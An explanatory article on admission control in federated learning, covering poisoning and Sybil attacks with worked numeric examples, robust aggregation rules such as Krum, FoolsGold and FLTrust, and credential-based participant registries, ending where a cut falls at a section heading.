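# Admission control for model updates in federated learning

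## How federated learning works and where an update can be refused

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changed model to a central server, the coordinator. The coordinator combines these contributions into the next version. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) includes Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" detector among the early uses, and lists proposed uses in drug discovery, health records and reinsurance.

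The coordinator never sees the training records. This protects the people in them, but it also means that an update trained on falsified records looks like any other update, a long list of numbers. Admission control is the set of checks a coordinator uses to decide whether to accept an update.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" and set out the procedure that later work builds on. A round goes like this:

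1. The coordinator chooses some participants and sends each of them the current shared model, written $w_t$, with a program for training it.
2. Each participant runs the program on its own records. The program usually makes several passes over the data and at each step shifts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) a little, so as to reduce its errors.
3. The participant returns a model update, which is either the new weights or their difference from $w_t$.
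4. The coordinator combines the updates into $w_{t+1}$, and the next round starts from there.

A model for phones takes somewhere between 500 and 10,000 rounds, in Avent and colleagues' rough figures, spread over one to ten days.

The combining rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

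Here $S_t$ is the set of participants whose updates the coordinator combines in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights that participant $k$ returns, and $n_k is the number of records that participant $k$ declares. If participants report their counts honestly, weighting by $n_k$ is sensible because every record then counts equally in the error they jointly try to reduce, whichever participant holds it. But the coordinator cannot check the counts, because it cannot see the records.

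Suppose ten hospitals hold 1,000 records each, so each has a tenth of the weight in the average. An eleventh identity then joins and declares 10,000 records. It gets half the weight, and each hospital's share drops to a twentieth. If all ten hospitals return 0.2 for one number in the model and the newcomer returns −1.0, the result is −0.4, whereas the hospitals alone would have produced 0.2. If the newcomer had declared 1,000 records, the result would have been about 0.09.

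A large weight also makes an attack less conspicuous. Suppose the newcomer wants the combined value to be exactly 0.9 and can guess what the hospitals will send. It needs to submit 1.6 if it has half the weight and 7.9 if it has an eleventh, and a 7.9 is easy to spot among ten values of 0.2. Capping the declared size would counter this lie, but not ten false identities that declare 1,000 records each and so together hold half the weight. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out both ways to dominate the mean.

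Averaging also requires the participants to have started from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. Averaging two networks produced a bad model if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, the average made clearly smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. An update is therefore meaningful only relative to the model its sender started from, and even an honest update may do harm if it is applied to a different model from that one.

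### Organisations and devices

Federations come in two broad types, which differ considerably in what a coordinator can know about a sender. In a cross-silo federation, the participants are organisations, such as hospitals, or data centres in different places. In a cross-device federation, they are phones or other small devices. The table follows Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
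|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | typically 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Identity | the coordinator can address each participant by name | the coordinator uses no identifiers for individual devices |
| Participation | a participant may join every round | a device will probably join only once per training task |
| Reliability | relatively high | 5% or more of the devices in a round fail or drop out |

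A coordinator can keep a membership list and a history for each of twenty named hospitals, but with a hundred million anonymous phones it mostly has to judge by what arrives with the update. A bad participant also matters more among hospitals, because one hospital out of ten contributes a large share of every round, while one phone among thousands may hardly affect the result.

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, notes that the most prominent production systems are cross-device. Some tests of admission checks use cross-silo settings instead. Tertulino and colleagues, for example, simulated ten hospitals, and results from a setting like theirs may not hold for phones.

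In proposing the original design, McMahan and colleagues observed that updates can be averaged without knowing where they came from, and suggested that participants could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. They put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. A coordinator can refuse updates based on who sent them only if participants give up some of that anonymity.

### Honest differences, faults and attacks

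Federated data is usually not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), because the distribution differs from one participant to the next. A children's hospital and a cardiac centre see different patients, and a change to the model that reduces errors at one may increase them at the other. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where a participant's local error, as a function of the model's weights, can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the error over all participants' data. If every participant's records were instead drawn at random from one common pool, honest updates would look roughly alike, and an odd one would be suspicious.

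Refusing updates is hard mainly because an unusual update may be honest. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each update is from the middle of the updates in its round, and treats a large distance as a sign that the update is unusual, not as proof of malice. Uneven classes, unstable training or a real change in the data can all produce a large distance. A bug in the code that prepares the records can also spoil an update by accident.

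For deliberate attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy. In its March 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use "poisoning" for any attack during training. An adversary can poison the data from which a participant trains, or skip that and tamper with the model itself, which in federated learning means sending a malicious update. The aims vary:

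- Untargeted poisoning, which NIST lists as availability poisoning, degrades the model across the board until it is useless. It usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. In federated learning it also tends to require control of a large share of the participants.
- Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small number of chosen inputs.
- A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present in the input, while accuracy on everything else can stay good.

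Usage varies, and Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" attacks as one category. Their example is a classifier that learns to label green cars as birds when a small mark appears in the picture. They also describe a variant with no mark, in which the model mislabels every green car. A coordinator that checks only overall accuracy could miss either attack.

Most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly, according to Vassilev and colleagues, though a backdoor lasts longer when the attacker places it in weights that the model otherwise hardly uses. Refusing these participants' later updates early can therefore help even after the server has accepted a bad one, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recover.

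Adversaries differ in their position as well as their goals. One adversary may run many false identities, called Sybil identities, like the ten invented hospitals above. An insider is a participant with valid credentials who submits harmful updates, such as a real hospital where someone has reversed the labels in the training data so that patients who died count as survivors. Either kind of adversary may aim at a backdoor or at general damage.

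### What admission control decides

Admission control, in the exact sense, is the decision, made before combination, whether a submitted update may count towards the next shared model. A small change to the averaging formula makes this visible:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k z_k\, a_k\, w_{t+1}^{k}}{\sum_k z_k\, a_k}, \qquad z_k \in \{0,1\},\quad a_k \ge 0$$

The sum now runs over all the updates that arrived. The switch $z_k$ is the admission decision and $a_k$ is the weight of an admitted update. Plain federated averaging sets every $z_k$ to 1 and $a_k$ to the declared sample size. Setting $z_k$ to 0 for the eleventh identity in the example returns each of the ten hospitals to a weight of one tenth, whatever sample size that identity declared. Janardhan and colleagues separate eligibility from weight this way so that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed identity check. If no update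 in a round is eligible, the formula's denominator is zero, and their coordinator keeps the old model and refers the round for review.

Admission control is easily confused with three related functions. One is client selection, which decides whom to invite before there is any update to judge. Its usual purposes are practical. *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026) lists convergence speed and communication efficiency among them, and a phone may qualify simply because it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. An invited participant's update can still be refused. The two functions overlap when a coordinator uses the quality of past updates to decide on future invitations.

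An aggregation rule determines how the coordinator combines the updates it has admitted. Averaging is one such rule; others, such as the coordinate-wise median or Krum, limit the influence of outliers. These rules work on the submitted numbers, while an admission check can also use other evidence, such as a signature or a licence. Some methods both check updates and combine them, so *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, classes as robustness both methods that improve the learning outcome despite falsified updates and methods that protect the integrity of the aggregation step.

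Ordinary access control checks only who may call a service, not what they send once admitted. In *iGRAIL*, Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026) describe a healthcare system that also checks the updates and combines only those that are authorised, authentic, fresh and unaltered. They acknowledge that an authenticated participant can still send a harmful update that cryptographic checks alone will not detect.

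In practice a coordinator makes three decisions in order. First, it accepts or refuses the submitted update. Second, it assigns an accepted update a weight, which may be lower than the sender's declared sample size would give it. Third, it decides whether to publish the combined model. A quarantined update has not yet been accepted, so its weight is zero, though the coordinator may study it.

The publishing decision needs its own check because updates that each look acceptable can still add up to a bad model. *CARE-FL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on small devices, includes a simple one. The coordinator builds a trial model and tests it on its own validation data. If accuracy has fallen by no more than a set threshold, the coordinator keeps the model. Otherwise, it tries smaller steps in the same direction until the model passes. This check is meant to keep training stable, not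 to defend against attacks, and a backdoor that does not lower accuracy would presumably pass. It also decides only which model participants receive in the next round. Release to users is a further step, for which Avent and colleagues describe manual quality assurance, live comparison with the previous version and a staged rollout.

To make these decisions the coordinator can ask four things about an update, and the answers catch different failures:

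- Who sent it? A good answer shuts out strangers and Sybil identities but not insiders.
- For which model? This catches stale and replayed updates, and updates for another version of the model. A malicious update for the right version passes.
- From what data and code? Evidence on this point can expose a modified training program, though an approved program will also train on falsified records.
- What does it do? Tests of behaviour can reveal damage whoever the sender is. They can miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data, and they can turn away an honest hospital with unusual patients.

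Tertulino and colleagues measured one of these gaps. Their credential check rejected every unauthorised submission but admitted updates from credentialed hospitals that had flipped their own training labels.

Privacy technology can prevent the coordinator from checking what an update does. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see the sum of the updates in a round but no individual update. It hides malformed or poisoned updates from a curious coordinator along with legitimate ones, which is why Avent and colleagues list the inability to enforce well-formed inputs among its limitations.

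## Robust aggregation and the assumptions it depends on

A coordinator that has admitted a bad update can still limit the damage through the rule by which it combines updates. Averaging sets no limit. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single hostile participant who knows what the others will send can make any weighted average come out at whatever value it likes, so long as its own weight is not zero. It submits whatever makes up the difference, like the newcomer among the ten hospitals who needed a 7.9. ("Byzantine" is the computing term for a participant that may send anything at all, through malice or through a fault.)

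Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result. Suppose four honest participants submit 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one number in the model, and a hostile one submits 100. The mean is 20.8, but the median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. If the adversary adds identities that also submit 100, the median is 1.1 with three hostile identities in total, which is still a value an honest participant sent. It rises to 50.55 with four and 100 with five.

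### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that apply this idea to each of a model's weights separately. Let $n$ now be the number of updates in a round (not of records), $f$ the number of hostile ones, and $g_{i,j}$ the change that participant $i$ proposes to weight $j$. The coordinate-wise median is

$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(g_{1,j}, \dots, g_{n,j})$$

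For the trimmed mean, the coordinator sorts the $n$ values for each weight, drops the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest, and averages the rest. If $g_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value,

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} g_{(i),j}$$

With $k = 1$, the five values in the example give 1.03. If a second 100 is added, the rule drops only one of the two and the result is 25.8. So $k$ has to be at least $f$, but below $n/2$ so that some values are left to average. The coordinator doesn't know $f$, so it may set $k$ too low and include hostile values, or too high and discard honest ones unnecessarily.

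When fewer than half the participants are hostile and $k$ is large enough, both rules keep the combined value of each weight between the lowest and highest honest values. They also ignore declared sample sizes, so a participant gains nothing by inflating its own, but an attacker can still gain influence by creating fake participants.

Yin and colleagues' guarantees assume that every participant's records come from the same distribution. If each participant holds $r$ records and a fraction $\alpha$ of participants is hostile, they show that for a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, where the error has a single bowl-shaped minimum) no method can push the error below roughly

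$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as more participants join, so if a fixed share of participants is hostile, adding more doesn't remove the error from the first term. The trimmed mean attains this rate, and the median nearly does.

Treating each weight separately can increase the error in large models. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about how honest updates vary, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, this factor is 1,000.

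Robust aggregation can fail even when every participant is honest. Suppose three participants hold quite different data and propose the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average moves each weight by 1/3. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from any of them.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and picks the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. If the total included distant updates, two colluding participants could defeat the rule. One would send a remote update to shift the centre of the whole set, and the other would submit the shifted centre.

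1. The coordinator assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are hostile.
2. For each update $g_i$ it finds the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, $N_i$, and computes the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

3. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update, and the coordinator discards the rest.

In the example with one hostile value, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so Krum scores each value using its two nearest neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, the 0.9 and the 1.1 each score 0.02, and the 100 scores about 19,600. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates.

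The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $f$ of the $n$ participants are hostile. With ten participants, it allows at most three hostile ones, while the median can tolerate four. The proof also requires honest updates to be independent estimates of the same correct direction, with a spread that is small compared with the size of the step. The computation grows with the square of $n$.

How much error does the guarantee allow? *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly adapted Krum. If $\bar{g}$ is the mean of the honest updates and $V$ is their average squared distance from it, then

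$$\lVert g_{\text{Krum}} - \bar{g} \rVert^2 \le 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right) V$$

For 100 participants, the factor in front of $V$ is 6.75 with ten hostile, 18 with forty and 153 with forty-nine. $V$ matters just as much, because the rule guarantees only that the result is close relative to how far honest participants differ. If their data differ a lot, the result can be far off and still meet the guarantee.

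Krum also needs a value for $f$, so *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses it with an assumed number of Byzantine clients that may differ from the true number.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping caps the length of each update. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, list it among the standard defences, with the assumption that limiting an update's length limits the harm it can do. With a threshold $\tau$, the coordinator replaces each update by

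$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

and then averages. With $\tau = 1.1$, the 100 in the example becomes 1.1 and the mean is 1.02, which is excellent. But a hostile −100 becomes −1.1, and the mean drops to 0.58. Clipping shortens an update without turning it round, and the cap applies to each identity. Five identities that send −100 would pull the mean to −0.17, past zero and in the wrong direction.

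### Why no rule survives a hostile half

Suppose a coordinator receives eight anonymous updates for one number in the model, four near 1.0 and four near 100. The honest participants may have sent the values near 1.0 and an adversary the values near 100, or the reverse. The right value is about 1.0 in the first case and about 100 in the second, but the coordinator receives the same eight numbers in both, so a rule that uses only those numbers cannot distinguish the cases. A compromise of 50 is wrong in both cases, and choosing between 1.0 and 100 at random is wrong half the time.

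The argument applies to any aggregation rule, however sophisticated, and to whole models as well as single numbers. An adversary with more than half the identities can do at least as well as one with exactly half, because it can let the surplus identities behave honestly.

This argument assumes that both groups look like plausible honest participants. If the coordinator knew beforehand that no honest value could be as high as 100, it could discard the second group. Once the hostile share may reach one half, the coordinator needs information like this from outside the updates.

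### Similarity as a warning sign

FoolsGold appears to break this limit. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* for an adversary with many false identities, or Sybils. They first showed that two Sybils can be enough to corrupt a model trained with plain averaging. Ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit, and the two Sybils trained on 1s mislabelled as 7s. The resulting model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

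Fung and colleagues reasoned that Sybils with a common aim will send updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. FoolsGold measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The coordinator does the following:

1. It adds up each participant's past updates into a history, $H_i = \sum_t g_i^{t}$.
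2. It computes the similarity $c_{ij} = \cos(H_i, H_j)$ for every pair, and notes each participant's highest value, $v_i = \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$.
3. An honest participant may happen to resemble a Sybil, so wherever $v_j > v_i$ the coordinator multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
4. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$ and divides all of these by the largest, so that at least one participant keeps full weight.
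5. It spreads the weights towards the extremes with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, where $\kappa$ is a setting, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and one honest participant has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Pardoning lowers the honest participant's similarity from 0.3 to about 0.09. After the last step, with $\kappa = 1$, the honest participant has weight 1 and both Sybils have weight 0.

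In Fung and colleagues' largest test, FoolsGold prevented an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest participants. It can work beyond the one-half limit because it adds the assumption that hostile updates are alike and honest ones are varied. If an adversary makes its updates as varied as honest ones, that difference disappears and the limit applies again. Slightly perturbed Sybils got past FoolsGold in Tertulino and colleagues' hospital simulation, and in Nijsse and colleagues' water-plant tests it admitted an optimised fabricated update in full.

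FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, which has no accomplices sending similar updates. In a test on network-intrusion records, it also wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend pairing it with a method designed for a bounded number of attackers, such as Multi-Krum. The pairing is a little awkward because Krum works best when honest updates are very similar, and FoolsGold penalises that similarity.

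Fung and colleagues' method compares participants' update histories in pairs, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) demonstrated this growth with timings. A phone that joins only once also has no history to compare, though most of Fung and colleagues' experiments compared current updates instead of histories.

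### A clean dataset or a verified identity

FLTrust uses outside information openly. In the method, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed, the coordinator collects a small clean dataset of its own, the root dataset. A hundred examples may do. Each round then works like this:

1. The coordinator trains the current model on the root dataset and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
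2. It gives each participant a trust score, $T_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$. An update that points away from $g_0$ scores zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that nobody gains influence through size.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \, g_i$$

For a model with two weights, let $g_0$, the update computed on the root dataset, be (1, 0). An honest update of (4, 3) has a trust score of 0.8 and is scaled down to (0.8, 0.6). A hostile update of (−100, 0) scores zero and is excluded. Another hostile update, (60, −80), points partly in the direction of $g_0$, so it scores 0.6 and is scaled down to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average of the two remaining updates is about (0.71, 0). The model still moves in the direction of $g_0$, but the hostile update has cancelled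 the honest update's change to the second weight.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against attackers who knew the rule and optimised against it. When 60% of participants were hostile and colluding, a network for classifying handwritten digits had an error rate of 0.04, the same as plain averaging with no attack. They also proved that the final error stays bounded for any number of hostile participants. The proof assumes that the training problem is strongly convex, which is generally untrue for neural networks, and that the root dataset and the participants' records come from the same distribution. The bound loosens as the number of weights grows relative to the size of the root dataset, so for a large network and a root dataset of a hundred examples, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

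The root dataset is hard to get in practice. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees typed on Gboard to create one. Tertulino and colleagues object that medical federations are set up to avoid having a server that holds representative clinical data. An unrepresentative root dataset would also hurt honest clients with unusual data. If a children's hospital's update were at right angles to $g_0$, for example, it would get no weight.

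Verified identity can also break the tie. If the coordinator knows that four of the eight senders are registered hospitals and the other four are not, swapping the groups changes what it sees, and it can refuse the unregistered four. In Tertulino and colleagues' simulation, the robust rules failed once Sybils made up half the participants, but the credential check kept the Sybils out. Malicious insiders pass that check, so the coordinator still needs an honest majority among the hospitals it has verified.

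### Attacks and uneven data below the limit

Keeping attackers below one half is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can optimise its updates to push the combined update as far as possible against the direction honest participants would take. *FoggyTrust* (2026) reports that Fang and colleagues built a general framework for such attacks and severely degraded both Krum and the trimmed mean. In Cao and colleagues' tests, an attack of this kind raised the error of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.10 to 0.90.

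The worked example illustrates how this can happen without contradicting any theorem about the median. Three hostile values moved the median from 1.0 to 1.1, which is at the edge of the honest range but still inside it. That shift is tiny for one weight, but similar shifts across millions of weights and hundreds of rounds, all chosen to point the wrong way, can ruin a model.

When data is uneven across participants, honest updates vary more, so an attacker's update can deviate further without standing out. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that Krum's guarantees assume tightly clustered honest updates, an assumption that non-IID data breaks. It also notes that ordinary variation in individual weights already comes close to the level at which coordinate-wise rules would filter. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed honest participants because the Sybils' updates were more similar to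 one another than the honest updates were.

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) compared several rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten participants held uneven shares of the photographs, and three of them were hostile. In the stealthy attack, the hostile participants sent small perturbations that stayed within the spread of the honest updates. In the second attack, they reversed the sign of their honest updates, and in the third, they sent large random (Gaussian) noise. The table gives the final accuracy; guessing would score about 10%. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

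| Rule | Stealthy | Reversed sign | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether (fixed setting) | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Under the stealthy attack, every older robust rule did worse than no defence. Multi-Krum did worst, although three hostile participants out of ten is within its formal limit and Al-Masri set it to expect the true number. He attributes the results to a loss in performance that these rules always incur on non-IID data. That can't fully explain the median's result, because the median reached 71.3% under random noise with equally uneven data. It seems more likely that the stealthy updates exploited the variation among honest updates that uneven data produces.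 The trimmed mean collapsed under noise, presumably because it dropped fewer than three values at each end. Dropping three or more would have left only values within the honest range.

FedTether is Al-Masri's own rule. It measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and converts this into a score $z_i$, which is high when the distance is unusual for that round. It then gives the update a weight proportional to

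$$n_i \, e^{-\beta \max(0,\, z_i - 3)}$$

where $n_i$ is the declared number of records and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight falls. If no score exceeds 3, the rule is identical to federated averaging, so it costs nothing in a quiet round. In this test it matched or came close to the best rule in every column. However, none of the attackers adapted to it or colluded, and Al-Masri leaves coordinated attempts to shift the median to future work. The formula also reinstates declared sample sizes, so a participant with an ordinary-looking update could again gain weight by claiming more records.

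Robust aggregation can also fail in very small federations. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested four participants, two of whom colluded. The median and the trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging. With four participants they are the same rule, since dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the two whose average is the median. Krum recovered from the attack, but its results on untargeted attacks varied widely between runs. The recovery shows only that Krum worked against that particular attack, because its formal condition requires at least five participants for even one attacker, and no rule of this kind can offer a guarantee when half the participants are hostile.

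### Voting between groups

In a voting scheme, the coordinator splits the participants into separate groups and trains a model in each, instead of combining everyone's updates into one model. When a new input arrives, each model predicts a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A hostile participant can corrupt its own group's model completely, but it cannot affect the others.

This makes a simple proof possible. Let the margin $\Delta(x)$ be the number of votes for the correct class on input $x$, minus the votes for the runner-up, with a small correction for ties. A hostile participant can at worst take one vote from the correct class and give it to the runner-up, which lowers the margin by two. The prediction therefore survives $m$ hostile participants, whatever they send, if

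$$\Delta(x) \ge 2m$$

If 15 of 20 groups vote for the correct class and three vote for the runner-up, the margin is 12 and the answer is safe against six hostile participants. The certified accuracy for $m$ is the share of test inputs whose correct answer is safe against $m$ hostile participants.

The earlier scheme FLCert assigns participants to groups by a hash of their identifiers, which is effectively random, so on non-IID data some groups miss whole classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each group as mixed as possible. Every participant first trains for one pass over its data. The coordinator then clusters the resulting updates to estimate which participants hold similar data, and assigns the members of each cluster to different groups.

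The evaluation of CARVY-FL used 100 simulated participants, each with data from only two of the ten classes in MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). CARVY-FL normally divided them into 20 groups of five. On MNIST with 50 training images per participant and no attackers, its certified accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as FLCert's 89.7%. CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five hostile participants and above 60% with up to nine. For FLCert, the corresponding limits were two and three.

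A single shared model had a certified accuracy of nearly 0% with one hostile participant. This follows from the definition, because one model provides only one vote and its margin can never reach two. The single model was also vulnerable to a real backdoor attack, which had a success rate of nearly 100% with one to three hostile participants.

The one-half limit applies here to groups. With 20 groups, ten hostile participants in ten different groups control half the votes, even though they are only a tenth of the federation. In Nakada and colleagues' backdoor tests, CARVY-FL did worse than FLCert in some cases with ten or eleven attackers. The researchers had spread the attackers across as many of CARVY-FL's groups as possible, whereas FLCert's hashing happened to put some of them in the same group. More groups would mean more votes, but each group would have fewer participants and a weaker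 model. Every prediction also requires running all 20 models.

Unlike hashing, CARVY-FL's grouping depends on the updates that participants send, and Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could manipulate its own update to influence which group it joins. If that also moved honest participants into different groups, one attacker would affect more than one group and the proof would no longer cover the case. The certificate is also expressed as a number of hostile participants, so it offers little assurance if one adversary can register unlimited identities.

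## Who may submit: credentials and participant registries

The simplest way to stop an adversary from registering unlimited identities is to control registration. To do this, a coordinator needs a list of authorised participants, rules for joining and leaving the list, and a way to check that an update comes from a listed participant.

### The client registry

*Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes 14 reusable designs, the first of which is a client registry. The coordinator keeps a record of every device that connects, including its ID, the times it was online, and its computing power and storage. A device sends these details with its first model update. The record helps the coordinator find devices that fail, drop out or behave dishonestly. But it requires extra storage and communication, and it weakens privacy, because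 the times when a phone is online can reveal how its owner uses it.

Researchers seem to have paid registries little attention at first. Lo and colleagues found no registries in the 231 papers they reviewed, and took the design from two other papers and three real systems. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) later included a client registry among more than 30 measures of a federation's trustworthiness.

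A participant registry lists connected devices and records who authorised each participant, when the authorisation expires and whether anyone has revoked it. Admission control needs these authorisation records because a list of devices alone does not stop Sybil attacks, since an adversary that connects ten times gets ten entries.

### Verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about its holder, for example that the holder is a licensed hospital. An issuer signs the statement, the holder presents it, and a verifier checks it.

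Papadopoulos, Abramson and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning*, simulated a federation that uses such credentials. It had three hospitals, a researcher who coordinated the training, a UK National Health Service trust that issued the hospitals' credentials, and a regulator that issued the researcher's. To accept a credential, the verifier has to confirm five things:

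1. The signature matches the issuer's public key, which the verifier looks up on a public ledger.
2. The holder knows a secret number built into the credential. It can prove this without revealing the number.
3. The issuer has the authority to issue this kind of credential.
4. The issuer has not revoked the credential.
5. The details meet the federation's requirements, such as an expiry date that has not passed.

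The third check is essential for keeping Sybils out, since anyone can sign a statement about themselves. When Papadopoulos and colleagues sent in malicious agents without proper credentials, the software rejected them. It also rejected a credential that an agent had signed for itself. The verifier never has to contact the issuer. The hospitals check the researcher's credential too, which protects them from an impostor who sends out models designed to leak their training data.

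Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the issuer or a credentialed hospital gets a valid credential. Tertulino and colleagues reviewed several earlier systems that use credentials in federated learning and found that none of the evaluations tested how the credential check affects the model during a Sybil attack.

### How TBFL admits a hospital

Tertulino and colleagues built a system called TBFL to fill that gap. Its participant registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared ledger. Many computers keep copies of the ledger and run the same program, so no single hospital or coordinator can change the rules or the record.

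A hospital joins once:

1. It shows its licence and accreditation to the issuer, which might be a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's own governing body.
2. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs a credential that contains the hospital's ledger address, an issue time and an expiry time.
3. Anyone can then pass the credential to the registry, which checks it and marks the address as authorised.

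The registry accepts a credential for address $a$ only if the issuer's signature is valid and

$$m_a < t_{\text{issued}} \le t_{\text{now}} < t_{\text{expires}}$$

Here $m_a$ is the issue time of the last credential the registry accepted for that address or the time of the last revocation, whichever is later.

The registry sets a lower limit on a credential's issue date because credentials on the ledger are public and anyone can copy them. Suppose the issuer signs a one-year credential for a hospital on 1 March and revokes it on 1 June. If someone submits a copy on 2 June, its signature is still valid and it has not expired, but the registry rejects it because it was issued before the revocation. If the issuer signs a new credential on 1 July, the hospital can return.

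In every round, the hospital trains the model and computes a digest of its update, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if any number in the update changes. It sends the digest to the registry from its own address and sends the update privately to the coordinator. The registry records the digest only if the sender is authorised at that moment. The coordinator computes the digest of the update it received and admits the update only if this matches the recorded digest. The ledger never holds the model, so the ledger cost doesn't depend on the model's size.

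Once the issuer revokes a hospital, the revocation blocks every later digest from that hospital, even in the same round. But the coordinator still includes any update whose digest the registry recorded before the revocation, even a poisoned one committed a minute earlier. The coordinator could presumably close this gap by checking the registry again just before combining the updates, although the hospital's updates from earlier rounds would remain in the model.

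Tertulino and colleagues set four security goals:

- Only updates from participants that the issuer authorised contribute to the model.
- Nobody can gain authorisation with a credential that is forged, expired, revoked, out of date or issued to someone else.
- The ledger keeps a tamper-evident record of every authorisation and every admitted digest, with its sender.
- The coordinator uses only updates that match the digest admitted for their sender in the current round.

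TBFL provably meets these goals if the issuer is honest and its signing key is safe, the signatures and digests are cryptographically secure, the ledger preserves its records and eventually includes every valid transaction, and the coordinator follows the protocol and combines exactly the admitted updates. The proof covers access only, so an admitted update may still be harmful.

TBFL has two main versions. The one described above checks signed credentials on the ledger. In the simpler one, the issuer itself checks each hospital's credential and adds the hospital's address to an allowlist. Tertulino and colleagues used the allowlist in the training experiments and tested the signed credentials separately.

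### TBFL under Sybil attack

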